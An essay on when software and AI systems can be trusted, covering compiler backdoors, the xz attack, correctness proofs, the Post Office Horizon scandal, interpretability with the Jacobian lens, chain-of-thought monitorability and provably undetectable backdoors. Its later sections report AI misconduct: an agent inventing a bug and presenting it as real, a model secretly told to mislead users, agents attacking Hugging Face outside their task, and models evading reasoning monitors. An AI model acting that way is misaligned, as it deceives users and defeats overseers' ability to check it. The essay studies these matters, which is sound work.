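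The test also depends on T. On a mailing list, Jeremiah Orians objected that Wheeler's method solves nothing unless the user already has a trustworthy compiler or two compilers that don't share a flaw. Wheeler (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, replied that his dissertation explains how to get them. T can have flaws, or even contain malicious code, as long as they don't affect this compilation. The engineer can choose T after the attacker has finished, or write a simple one herself, so an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler she might pick. This seems a good answer for someone who can find unrelated compilers. Volunteers tested a small compiler called GNU Mes with three versions of one well-known compiler on three Linux systems, and all the results matched. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence because the systems had so much in common.

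Another approach is to start with a program small enough for a person to check. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes a project that starts from a 357-byte program. That program builds a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a modern compiler. Both approaches still require trust in the processor. Wheeler says his method could apply to chips in principle, but two chips are much harder to compare than two files.

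Wheeler accepts that people have to trust one another, and thinks the real problem was that nobody could independently check whether a binary matched its source. His method largely solves that problem. Thompson was therefore too pessimistic about reading source code, which is worth doing when someone has also checked the compiler. But the method can't show whether the people who wrote the source meant well.

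### The back door in xz

Most software users don't test compilers, but many now benefit from a simpler check that relies on reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source under the same conditions gets exactly the same binary. If the triage company's build is reproducible, the hospital's engineer can compile the source she inspected and compare the result with the file on the hospital's computers. If the two match, she knows the company installed the program it showed her.

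In March 2024 a programmer named Andres Freund found a back door in xz, a compression program that many Linux systems use. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund explains that he had been investigating why remote logins on his test machines had become slow. Failed login attempts were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz, which some Linux systems load as part of ssh, the program that handles remote logins. Malka explains that anyone with a certain secret key could have used the back door to run commands on an affected machine. Apart from pre-release software, few systems had installed the new versions of xz that contained the back door by then.

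The attacker used the name Jia Tan. According to Malka, he spent about three years on the project, contributed useful work, and won enough trust to become a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes and publish releases. He hid most of the malicious code in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed files for testing. These did nothing until a few lines in a build script unpacked them. He put those lines only in the release archives, the packages of source files that Linux distributors download and compile.

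Reproducible builds show only that a binary came from a particular source. In the case of xz, the source in the release archive was malicious, so a distributor who rebuilt from it would have got the same binary as everyone else, including the back door.

Malka proposes building xz twice, once from the maintainer's archive and once from the copy that the hosting site generates from the repository. A difference between the resulting binaries would be a reason to investigate. Comparing the source files works less well, because maintainers often have good reasons to add files, such as manuals, to an archive. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) makes a similar point about the differences between archives and repositories, and adds that checking them by hand is hard and boring. The people who do it would be more useful reading the source itself.

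Malka's check would probably have caught the actual attack. But Jia Tan could also have added the extra lines to the repository, since he had permission to change it. The two builds would then have matched, and the attack would have failed only if somebody had read the lines and understood them. They looked like ordinary, commented parts of a build script. He presumably kept them out of the repository because more people read it, so the check would at least have forced him to take a bigger risk. It couldn't have shown that a contributor with a good record was planning to misuse his position.

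### What a correctness proof proves

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs would never give people much confidence in real software. Mathematicians, they said, believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to others, found mistakes, and used the result in their work. A proof that a large program is correct is long and dull, and nobody wants to discuss it, so it gets none of this scrutiny. The specification of a real program may also be as long and messy as the program.

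Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted programmers to develop each program together with its proof, called the article a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. Proof checkers, which researchers built later, are a better reply. A proof checker is a program that examines every step of a formal proof. People have to trust the checker, but it can be short enough for many of them to study, and they can use it for thousands of proofs. This largely answers the worry that nobody will read a long proof, but somebody still has to read the specification.

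Suppose the triage company proves that its software never opens a file in the folder of psychiatric records. A technician later copies those records to a backup folder, and the software reads them there. The proof is still correct, but the specification covered only the original folder, and the hospital wanted to protect the records wherever they were stored.

James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish what an abstract machine would do, because people define that machine by rules. But only observation can show whether a physical computer follows those rules, so he concluded that no proof can guarantee what will happen when a program runs. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal, calling the article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. Fetzer's critics complained that he was attacking a claim that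 people who work on verification don't make, since they know that hardware can fail.

Fetzer seems right about what a proof can establish, but his argument doesn't show how much a proof is worth to a buyer in practice, which is partly an empirical question too. Some of the best evidence is in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang and colleagues. They wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the binaries. If the results differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly.

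Over three years, Yang's team used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, to test compilers. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes translated a program incorrectly without warning. This included CompCert, whose developers had used a proof checker to show that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. CompCert's bugs lay outside the part that the proof covered. After its developers fixed them, Csmith found no more wrong translations in about six years of processor time.

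One of the CompCert bugs illustrates Fetzer's point. The compiler sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits the processor allows. CompCert's mathematical description of the processor left out this limit, so the proof did not cover it. The next program in the chain rejected the faulty instruction, so the bug did no harm.

CompCert does less than GCC or LLVM to make programs run fast, so its developers had fewer chances to make mistakes. Random testing can also miss bugs. But Yang's team found many bugs in the other compilers in the kind of work that CompCert's proof covered, and none in that part of CompCert. A buyer choosing between two otherwise similar pieces of software has good reason to prefer the one with the proof, after checking what the proof assumes.

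### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

People often have to decide whether to rely on code that they can't inspect. Criminal courts in England handle this by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. In the Post Office scandal, sub-postmasters who had no way to get such evidence were wrongly convicted.

Many British post offices are run by subpostmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them responsible for money missing from their branches. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. In 2015, for example, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 between two branches. The screen froze, she pressed the key several more times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, leaving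 her apparently £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found 112 similar cases over five years.

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself, usually for theft or false accounting. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her trial in 2010 that Horizon might be at fault, and her lawyers asked repeatedly for data that could show it. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

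Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone who wanted to use a computer record in court to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended abolishing this requirement. It thought the rule burdened prosecutors and served little purpose, because most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from mistakes in entering data. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the courts went back to presuming that computers had been working properly, as they had presumed with mechanical instruments.

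The Law Commission's reasoning suits a broken clock better than a large program. Software can handle millions of transactions correctly and get one wrong when a screen freezes at a particular moment, and the wrong figure looks like all the others. The fault in the triage software that swaps two nurses' results would go unnoticed in the same way. The log might record that a nurse saw level two and did nothing, when her screen showed level four. If a patient died and prosecutors charged her, she would have to find evidence of a fault in someone else's software.

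The presumption is weak in principle, because a defendant only needs to raise real doubt about the computer before the prosecution has to prove that it worked. But the subpostmasters struggled to raise that doubt without the error logs, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held. The presumption wasn't the only cause of the convictions. The code was faulty, and the Post Office failed in both honesty and competence by insisting that Horizon was robust and not disclosing evidence that it wasn't. A fairer rule might have exposed these failures sooner by requiring the Post Office to produce the logs before it could use Horizon's figures.

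In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmasters' knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. In 2024 an act of Parliament quashed hundreds more but left the presumption unchanged.

Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed replacing the presumption in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021). A party relying on a computer record would first have to disclose the system's known faults, security reviews and record of changes. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on how to reform the presumption, and suggested excluding everyday material such as text messages and photographs from any new rule. That seems sensible, since few people dispute that a phone displayed a message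 correctly, and requiring proof each time would slow many trials. Cases where software has calculated or decided something, as Horizon did, are harder.

### When AI writes the code

Reading code, proving it correct and searching its error logs all take people's time, and AI systems now produce code much faster than people can read it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its learned model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and the figure doesn't measure how important the code was or how carefully anyone reviewed it.

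Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, studied how having AI write code affects programmers' attention. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched them complete security-related tasks with an AI assistant. None of the engineers they watched mentioned security in their first request to the assistant, even though some had just described the relevant dangers when interviewed. The engineers thought about security later, when they reviewed the code and had less time for it. They also tended to trust security-critical code about as much as routine code.

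The study had only fifteen participants, so it can't show how common this is. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models had surpassed by the time the study appeared. A better model might add the missing protections without being asked, but the programmers' habits could then matter more, because people who rarely find a mistake have less reason to look closely. Years of experience didn't reliably predict who did well, so hiring senior engineers may not solve the problem.

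Some of the engineers had invented precautions, such as limiting what the assistant could change. Others asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. Bappy and colleagues found that these precautions helped when people used them. But asking the assistant about security concerns relies on the model that wrote the code to find its own mistakes.

*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can't inspect everything AI agents write and shouldn't try. It proposes that programmers instead examine evidence for the code, such as which requirement each part meets, what the agent assumed, and where it was unsure. It also suggests that AI agents keep monitoring the code after its release. The paper doesn't include experiments to show how well this works. Examining evidence instead of all the code would save time, but if the agent that wrote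 the code also supplies the evidence, the programmer is relying on the agent's account of its own work, much as a director might rely on a company's report on its own tool.

Suppose the triage company adopts these methods. A learned model writes the software that keeps the tool away from psychiatric records, a second copy of the model reviews it, and the company's engineers read a summary. When the hospital's engineer asks why she should rely on this software, the company answers that the model is good at writing and reviewing code. When she asks how the company knows that, it points to its tests of the model, but the model wrote the testing software too. Her trust in the code now depends on trust in the learned model, which depends on trust in code that the model wrote.

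Pranav V and colleagues compare chains of AI agents with Thompson's chain of compilers. In their example, one agent designs a program and another writes it. A programmer who approved the design without reading it closely relies on the first agent every time she uses the second agent's code. Someone had to plant Thompson's attack deliberately, but an early mistake by an agent can pass through the whole chain without anyone intending it.

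AI-written code differs from Thompson's attack in one reassuring way. His tricks were invisible in the source, but anyone can read the code an AI writes, and Wheeler's method can still show that the binary matches it. However, too few people have time to read that code. A second model from another company could review it, much as T checks A in Wheeler's method. But Wheeler's engineer compares two files that should be identical, whereas two models that both approve a program may have missed the same flaw, especially if they learned from the same public code. The engineer also can't check a model's weights against a readable source, as she can with a binary, because weights have none, so finding any harmful tendency hidden in them requires a different kind of search.

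A correctness proof can partly replace trust in the model that wrote the code. The model can write both the program and the proof, and a small proof checker, which people wrote and studied before the model existed, can check every step. The engineer then doesn't need to trust the model about whether the program meets its specification. She still has to read the specification herself and notice that it protects a folder when the hospital wanted to protect the records. Much of the triage software has no such specification, and for that part she has to read the code, test it, or rely on the model.

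## What can be known by looking inside a neural network

Suppose the triage company publishes its training software, its patient records and the weights of its network, and the hospital's engineer downloads them all. She can enter the details of the woman whose heart attack symptoms are nausea and jaw pain, follow every multiplication, and confirm that the network puts her at level four. But she still won't understand why well enough to help her predict which other patients the network will get wrong.

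Philosophers call such a process opaque, and most start from a definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. Koskinen discusses *essential* opacity, a stronger kind that no amount of study can remove.

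Opacity in the weaker sense depends on who is looking and when. The temperature conversion in the triage software may be opaque to a nurse and clear to a programmer, and the nurse could learn to read it in an afternoon. Which elements are relevant can also vary. Humphreys observes that one reader of a mathematical proof may treat a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. He was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group can follow them in practice.

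The word "all" makes this a strict standard. A weather simulation and a triage network both count as opaque, although meteorologists can explain a good deal about why their simulation predicts rain. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits neural networks better because it allows research to make a network less opaque without making it fully transparent.

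*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes transparency of the algorithm, of its realisation in code, and of the way that code runs on particular hardware and data. In the triage software, the rule for converting temperatures is an algorithm, and the lines of code that carry it out are its realisation. What the computer did when two nurses pressed a key at the same instant is a fact about a particular run. An engineer could understand the rule and the code perfectly and still not know what happened in that run.

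A neural network involves two algorithms. One is the training procedure, which is short and appears in textbooks. The other is the procedure the trained network follows to get from a patient's symptoms to a level of urgency. The company makes the training procedure transparent, both as an algorithm and as code, by publishing its training software. Publishing the weights lets anyone repeat a run and inspect every number. But nobody has written down the procedure the network learned. The software that runs the network only multiplies and adds, and much the same software could run a network that distinguishes cats from dogs.

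### From three weights to billions

With a very small network, the engineer could work out the learned procedure from the weights. Suppose a model has three inputs, each either 0 or 1: *c* is 1 if the patient has chest pain, *p* is 1 if the pulse is over 100, and *a* is 1 if the patient is over sixty. Training has produced the weights 3, 2 and 1, and the model marks a patient as urgent if the score is at least 4:

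$$\text{score} = 3c + 2p + 1a$$

Chest pain alone scores 3, which isn't enough to count as urgent. Chest pain with a fast pulse scores 5, and chest pain in a patient over sixty scores 4. Without chest pain the score is never above 3. So the model's rule is that a patient is urgent if she has chest pain and at least one of the other two signs. There are only eight possible combinations, so the engineer can check them all.

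She can also see, without testing the model on any patients, that the rule never marks a patient without chest pain as urgent. The model will therefore miss every heart attack that causes nausea and jaw pain but no chest pain.

Even here, she can't interpret a weight by itself. If training had produced 0.5 for age instead of 1, chest pain in an older patient with a normal pulse would score 3.5, and age would no longer affect any decision, even though its weight would still be positive.

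Now suppose the model has a billion weights. Reading one per second would take nearly 32 years. The main difficulty, though, is that most of these weights multiply unnamed sums from earlier layers, whereas every weight in the small model multiplies something with a name, such as chest pain. Nobody could check every case either, because 300 yes-or-no inputs allow 2³⁰⁰ possible patients, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

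Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that "opacity" can refer to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people trying to understand it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning doesn't come from people's limitations. This might happen, for example, if a network has no short rule to find. If it combines thousands of weak clues, an accurate description of what it does might be almost as long as its list of weights, and a cleverer reader wouldn't understand it any better. Interpretability researchers are trying to find out how far this is true of large networks, which is partly an empirical question.

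### Finding a concept and testing it

Interpretability researchers mostly study activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes for a particular input. The activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to concepts people recognise.

One simple tool is a probe, a small statistical model that learns to detect a chosen concept, such as whether a text is in Spanish, from the network's activations. But a probe may detect information that the network contains and never uses. To show that the network uses a pattern, researchers have to change only that pattern and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

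Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers, *h*, which every layer updates. The list at the final layer determines which token comes next. The researchers wanted to know which words the numbers at an earlier layer, ℓ, dispose the model to produce, immediately or later on. They measured how a slight change in the list at layer ℓ would change the list at the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

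$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

The average matters because a single text would mix the model's general dispositions with whatever it was doing in that text. Multiplying the activations at layer ℓ by J<sub>ℓ</sub>, and converting the result as if it came from the final layer, gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. The J-space is their name for the part of the activations that a few of the lens's word patterns can describe.

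One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model correctly continued with "8". In its middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

They repeated this with 50 questions that each needed an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

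Swapping the intermediate concepts, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, such as "8", which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs. If the pattern for "spider" simply contained a bit of the pattern for "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same layers.

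Gurnee's team also built patterns for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the pattern's variance. Yet swapping it produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials on 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the outside part. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept's J-space patterns from changing in response. This is good evidence that the J-space carries the intermediate step in questions of this kind.

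Anthropic was studying its own models, so it matters whether outsiders get the same results. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from several experts Anthropic invited. One of them, Neel Nanda, leads research on interpreting language models at Google DeepMind. He reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He was convinced that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, but he suspected that some of the finer claims had other explanations or wouldn't hold for other models.

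### How much of the model this explains

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the J-space explains, because a pattern that varies little can still affect behaviour a great deal, as the spider questions show. Nobody has a single figure for the share of behaviour it explains, but other experiments by Gurnee and colleagues give some idea of which behaviour it does and doesn't explain.

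In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" during that task too, so a concept can appear in the lens without driving what the model is doing.

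A model can also use information in a form the lens can't detect. For example, a model can continue a text whose lines all break at about the same width, which requires some record of how long each line is. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and changing them changed the answer.

The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each point in the text, across a range of layers. At the highest setting, the model answered almost none of the questions that involved an unstated step. But it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, and it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions.

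The lens wouldn't work on the triage network, because that network outputs urgency levels and has no vocabulary. A hospital might use a language model for triage instead, but sorting patients into five levels may be more like judging whether a text is positive than like answering the question about spiders. If so, most of what the engineer wants to know would lie outside the J-space.

A training experiment shows how the explained share can vary between tasks. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection if someone interrupted its work, then tested it without interrupting. In one test, the model took over from an AI agent that had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, and had to summarise the agent's progress. An AI grader scored the summaries from 0 for admitting the invention to 1 for presenting it as real. The average score fell from 0.25 before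 training to 0.07 after.

The training had strengthened the patterns for many words about ethics and reflection. Removing 176 of these patterns raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25, so they seem to account for most of the improvement. In a second test, the model had secret instructions to mislead a user. Training lowered its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the relevant patterns raised it only to 0.23. Removing them also made the untrained model more deceptive, so even this partial reversal is hard to interpret.

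Gurnee's team says it can't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch a misbehaving model. Bad behavior that training has reinforced often enough might become automatic, like the line breaks. The lens also works one token at a time, so it can miss concepts that have no single-token name, and some of its word lists are uninterpretable.

Nanda expects the lens to raise many false alarms and to be more useful for suggesting explanations than confirming them. He was impressed by a case in which the model received fabricated search results and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection". (A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will read.) Nanda wrote that he wouldn't have thought of that explanation on first reading.

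### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading this chain of thought requires no special tools. But the text is evidence of what caused an answer only if the answer depended on it.

Nanda gives a reason to expect this on hard problems. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before producing a token. To do a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. One of the suppression experiments supports his argument. With its J-space suppressed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on mathematical word problems when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. The model was apparently using the written steps in place of the J-space.

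On easy problems, what a model writes may have little to do with how it reaches its answer. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache cite earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers bore little relation to how it had actually added them. A model can also work on one problem while writing about something else. Gurnee's team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. While it copied, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

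An incriminating chain of thought is therefore better evidence than an innocent one. When some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, they showed that they had this information during the attack. If they had written only about network settings, nobody could have concluded that they lacked it.

Reasoning that looks innocent is better evidence of good behaviour if misbehaviour often leaves a trace in the reasoning. Researchers call this property monitorability. In a hypothetical example, an agent misbehaves in 1,000 runs, and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 80% of them and misses 200. If the monitor catches only 40%, it misses 600, so halving its success rate triples the number of bad runs that look innocent.

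In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models in the model card for its new model, GPT-6 Astra (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). The card also reports significantly lower monitorability than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. Gizmodo pointed out that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

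OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, so it shows more about what the model can do than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning, as one would expect from Nanda's argument. It also reported that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Astra may therefore misbehave less often but leave fewer traces when it does, which would make it harder to confirm that its behaviour has improved.

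The "controllability" of a model's chain of thought is how well the model can follow instructions about what to write in its reasoning. Forkast reported that it had risen from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra, and called this an improvement. But a rise makes monitoring the chain of thought less reliable, because a model that can control what it writes there can also leave things out.

A change in design could further weaken written reasoning as a way to monitor models. Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes activations through the same layers more than once before producing a token. The model can therefore do more steps of computation without writing anything down, so it has less need for a chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.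 The experts were not necessarily alarmed that looping had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

### Behaviour planted in the weights

A dishonest developer might train a network to behave well except when it receives a secret signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in some cases, any inspection that finishes in a reasonable time would do hardly better than guessing at telling the altered model from an honest one.

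The proof, like much of modern encryption, assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. It also assumes that whoever trains the model is hiding the behaviour. The most general version applies to an inspector who can only try inputs and look at the outputs. For an inspector who can read the weights, the proof covers certain simple kinds of network and doesn't extend to large language models. It shows that behaviour can be hidden this way in principle, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done so.

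The result resembles Thompson's point about compilers, since in both cases an honest and careful inspector finds nothing. But Thompson's trick is absent only from the source code, and someone who can read processor instructions could find it in the compiled program. The inspector of a neural network finds nothing even when reading the weights, which are what runs.

Wheeler's remedy of compiling the source again and comparing the results is also hard to apply to a neural network. The nearest equivalent would be for the engineer to train the network again from the same records, software and random starting weights. If the new weights matched the old ones exactly, she would know that the old ones came from those inputs. But large training runs are expensive and often don't repeat exactly, and a dishonest developer could have hidden the behaviour in the choice of starting weights or in the records,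 which for a large language model contain more text than anyone can read.

The comparison with Thompson also leaves out harmful tendencies that nobody planted, such as those that OpenAI's broken training tasks rewarded. Nobody designed these to be hard to find, so Goldwasser's proof gives no reason to think that inspectors will miss them. Inspection sometimes works. When Gurnee's team applied the lens to a model that other training had made prone to writing malicious code, the words "secretly" and "trick" appeared. But the team already knew there was something to find, which an inspector of a new model wouldn't know.

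### Human minds are opaque too

Opacity doesn't rule out trust, since people trust each other without fully understanding one another. As Peters pointed out about scientists, people don't fully understand even their own minds. Dehaene and Naccache say that people do have insight into their own thinking, but mostly into slow, step-by-step thought. They also mention choice blindness. In the best-known experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Many didn't notice, and explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected.

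von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that transparency is a necessary condition for trust. If that meant knowing how someone's mind produces each decision, no patient could trust a doctor. But von Eschenbach also thinks it is more fruitful to make the whole system of people and technology around an AI trustworthy, and hospitals already treat their staff somewhat like this, with licences, supervision and second opinions.

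In some ways, researchers can learn more about a network than about a person. They can record every activation, run the same case a thousand times, and change one concept without changing the others. Dehaene and Naccache write that neuroscientists can still only dream of swapping the contents of a mind in this way.

But we know other things about people that we don't know about networks. The director is human and has spent her life among people, so she knows that nurses make more mistakes when tired or rushed, and roughly what those mistakes look like. If a new nurse handles 200 practice patients well and gives sensible reasons, the director can be fairly sure that a patch like the one that fooled image classifiers won't make the nurse mistake the next patient for an object.

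Gurnee's team found parallels between language models and human minds, but two systems that both keep intermediate results in a working memory can still go wrong in very different ways. Human working memory usually holds three or four items, while the J-space typically has about 25 word patterns active at once, although Dehaene and Naccache point out that several of these may belong to a single idea. People also forget much of what they have just read, whereas a language model can retrieve its activations from any earlier point in the text.

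People can reasonably rely on something without understanding how it works inside, as they do with human minds. Durán and Formanek argue similarly for opaque machines, in a view that Durán and Pozzi call computational reliabilism. But relying on a network may require more evidence than relying on a person. A nursing exam can be fairly short because the examiners already know a lot about how people learn and what mistakes they make. The triage network needs a longer exam that includes patient cases nobody would think to test a nurse on.

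## Whether a good track record is enough

If the triage network performs well on enough test cases, perhaps nobody needs to know how it works. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes Alex London's argument that doctors have often had no theory of why a treatment works, and that it would be odd to hold AI to a higher standard. If a hospital chose a less accurate tool because it was easier to explain, some patients' diseases would go undiagnosed.

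### Reliability without understanding

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, worked this idea into a theory, computational reliabilism. They were writing about computer simulations, and they compare the problem with an older one in mathematics. Nobody can examine every whole number, yet mathematicians claim to know things about all of them. They rely on methods such as mathematical induction, and a sceptic can then ask what justifies the methods. Their argument about simulations runs roughly as follows:

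1. Nobody can get access to, and check, every step by which a complex simulation reaches its result.
2. If a reasonable belief in the result required this, scientists could hardly ever reasonably believe one.
3. It doesn't require this. It is enough that a reliable process produced the result, and that scientists have good grounds outside the process for thinking it reliable.
4. So scientists can reasonably believe results that they can't follow.

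Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medical AI. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff can reasonably believe that a dose is right because the system is right most of the time.

The formal definition distinguishes a reliable process from a lucky one. Suppose a tool picks one of the five triage levels at random. It has one chance in 125 of getting the first three patients right, and if it does, its chance with the fourth is still one in five. A network that is right 96% of the time may have the same record after three patients, but its chance with the fourth is 96%. The definition explains why a lucky record gives no warrant, but the medical director can't use it to tell which kind of tool she has. It is also imprecise, since "most of the time" could mean 60% or 99.99%.

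Durán and Formanek use four indicators to judge whether a system is reliable. The first is verification and validation, comparing a program's answers with known solutions and real-world data. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the thing under study or only a quirk of the model. For example, an engineer could change a patient's postcode and see whether the triage level changes. The other two are the history of successes and failures with such methods, and expert judgement.

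So computational reliabilism requires more than a good track record. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might score well on a test, but it would not count as reliable on this theory, because experts have good reason to think that the shape of a face is no guide to crime. It is less clear how the indicators combine. Ganapini (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, a summary of Durán and Jongsma's paper, calls them "still quite unclear". The director, for example, would want to know how many good test results outweigh a cardiologist's doubts.

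Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanations instead. To explain an opaque program, developers often build a second program that displays what influenced the first one, perhaps as a heat map over an X-ray. A doctor who believes the heat map needs some reason to think it describes the first program correctly, and the second program may be just as opaque.

This is a good reason not to believe a heat map just because it looks convincing. But researchers can test an explanation, as Gurnee's team did when they swapped "spider" for "ant". An explanation can then have a track record of its own, and a reliabilist should be willing to rely on it. Durán and Jongsma seem undecided about this. Ferrario and Loi point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that Durán and Jongsma write both that more transparency is not always necessary and that transparency is necessary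 but not sufficient. Ferrario and Loi think the first claim fits the theory better, which seems right.

Even a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. In one of Durán and Jongsma's examples, an algorithm warns that a premature baby may develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the warning and say they are putting safety first.

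### Baron, Fan and Robertson

Computational reliabilism is about when to believe a result. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, asks whether trust needs an explanation, and concludes that the kinds of trust that matter for AI don't. He set out his reasoning in Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a radio interview. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some kinds of trust include an expectation of goodwill or moral commitment. They are reasonable only if we understand why the other party acts as it does.
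2. Current AI systems don't have minds capable of goodwill or moral commitment, so these kinds of trust are not appropriate for them.
3. Other kinds are appropriate, such as Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, or giving a system discretion over a task. For these, good evidence that the system works is enough.
4. So explanation is not necessary for any kind of trust that is appropriate for AI.

The first premise concedes a good deal to Baron's opponents. Someone who asks a friend to look after her cat and counts on his goodwill needs some idea of why he is doing it. The second premise is close to Ryan's view. The argument depends mostly on the third, which Baron supports with a story about an alien device found in a field. The device recommends recipes, and over time its owner discovers that she likes nearly all of them. Nobody can explain the device, even in principle, but it seems perfectly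 reasonable for her to rely on it.

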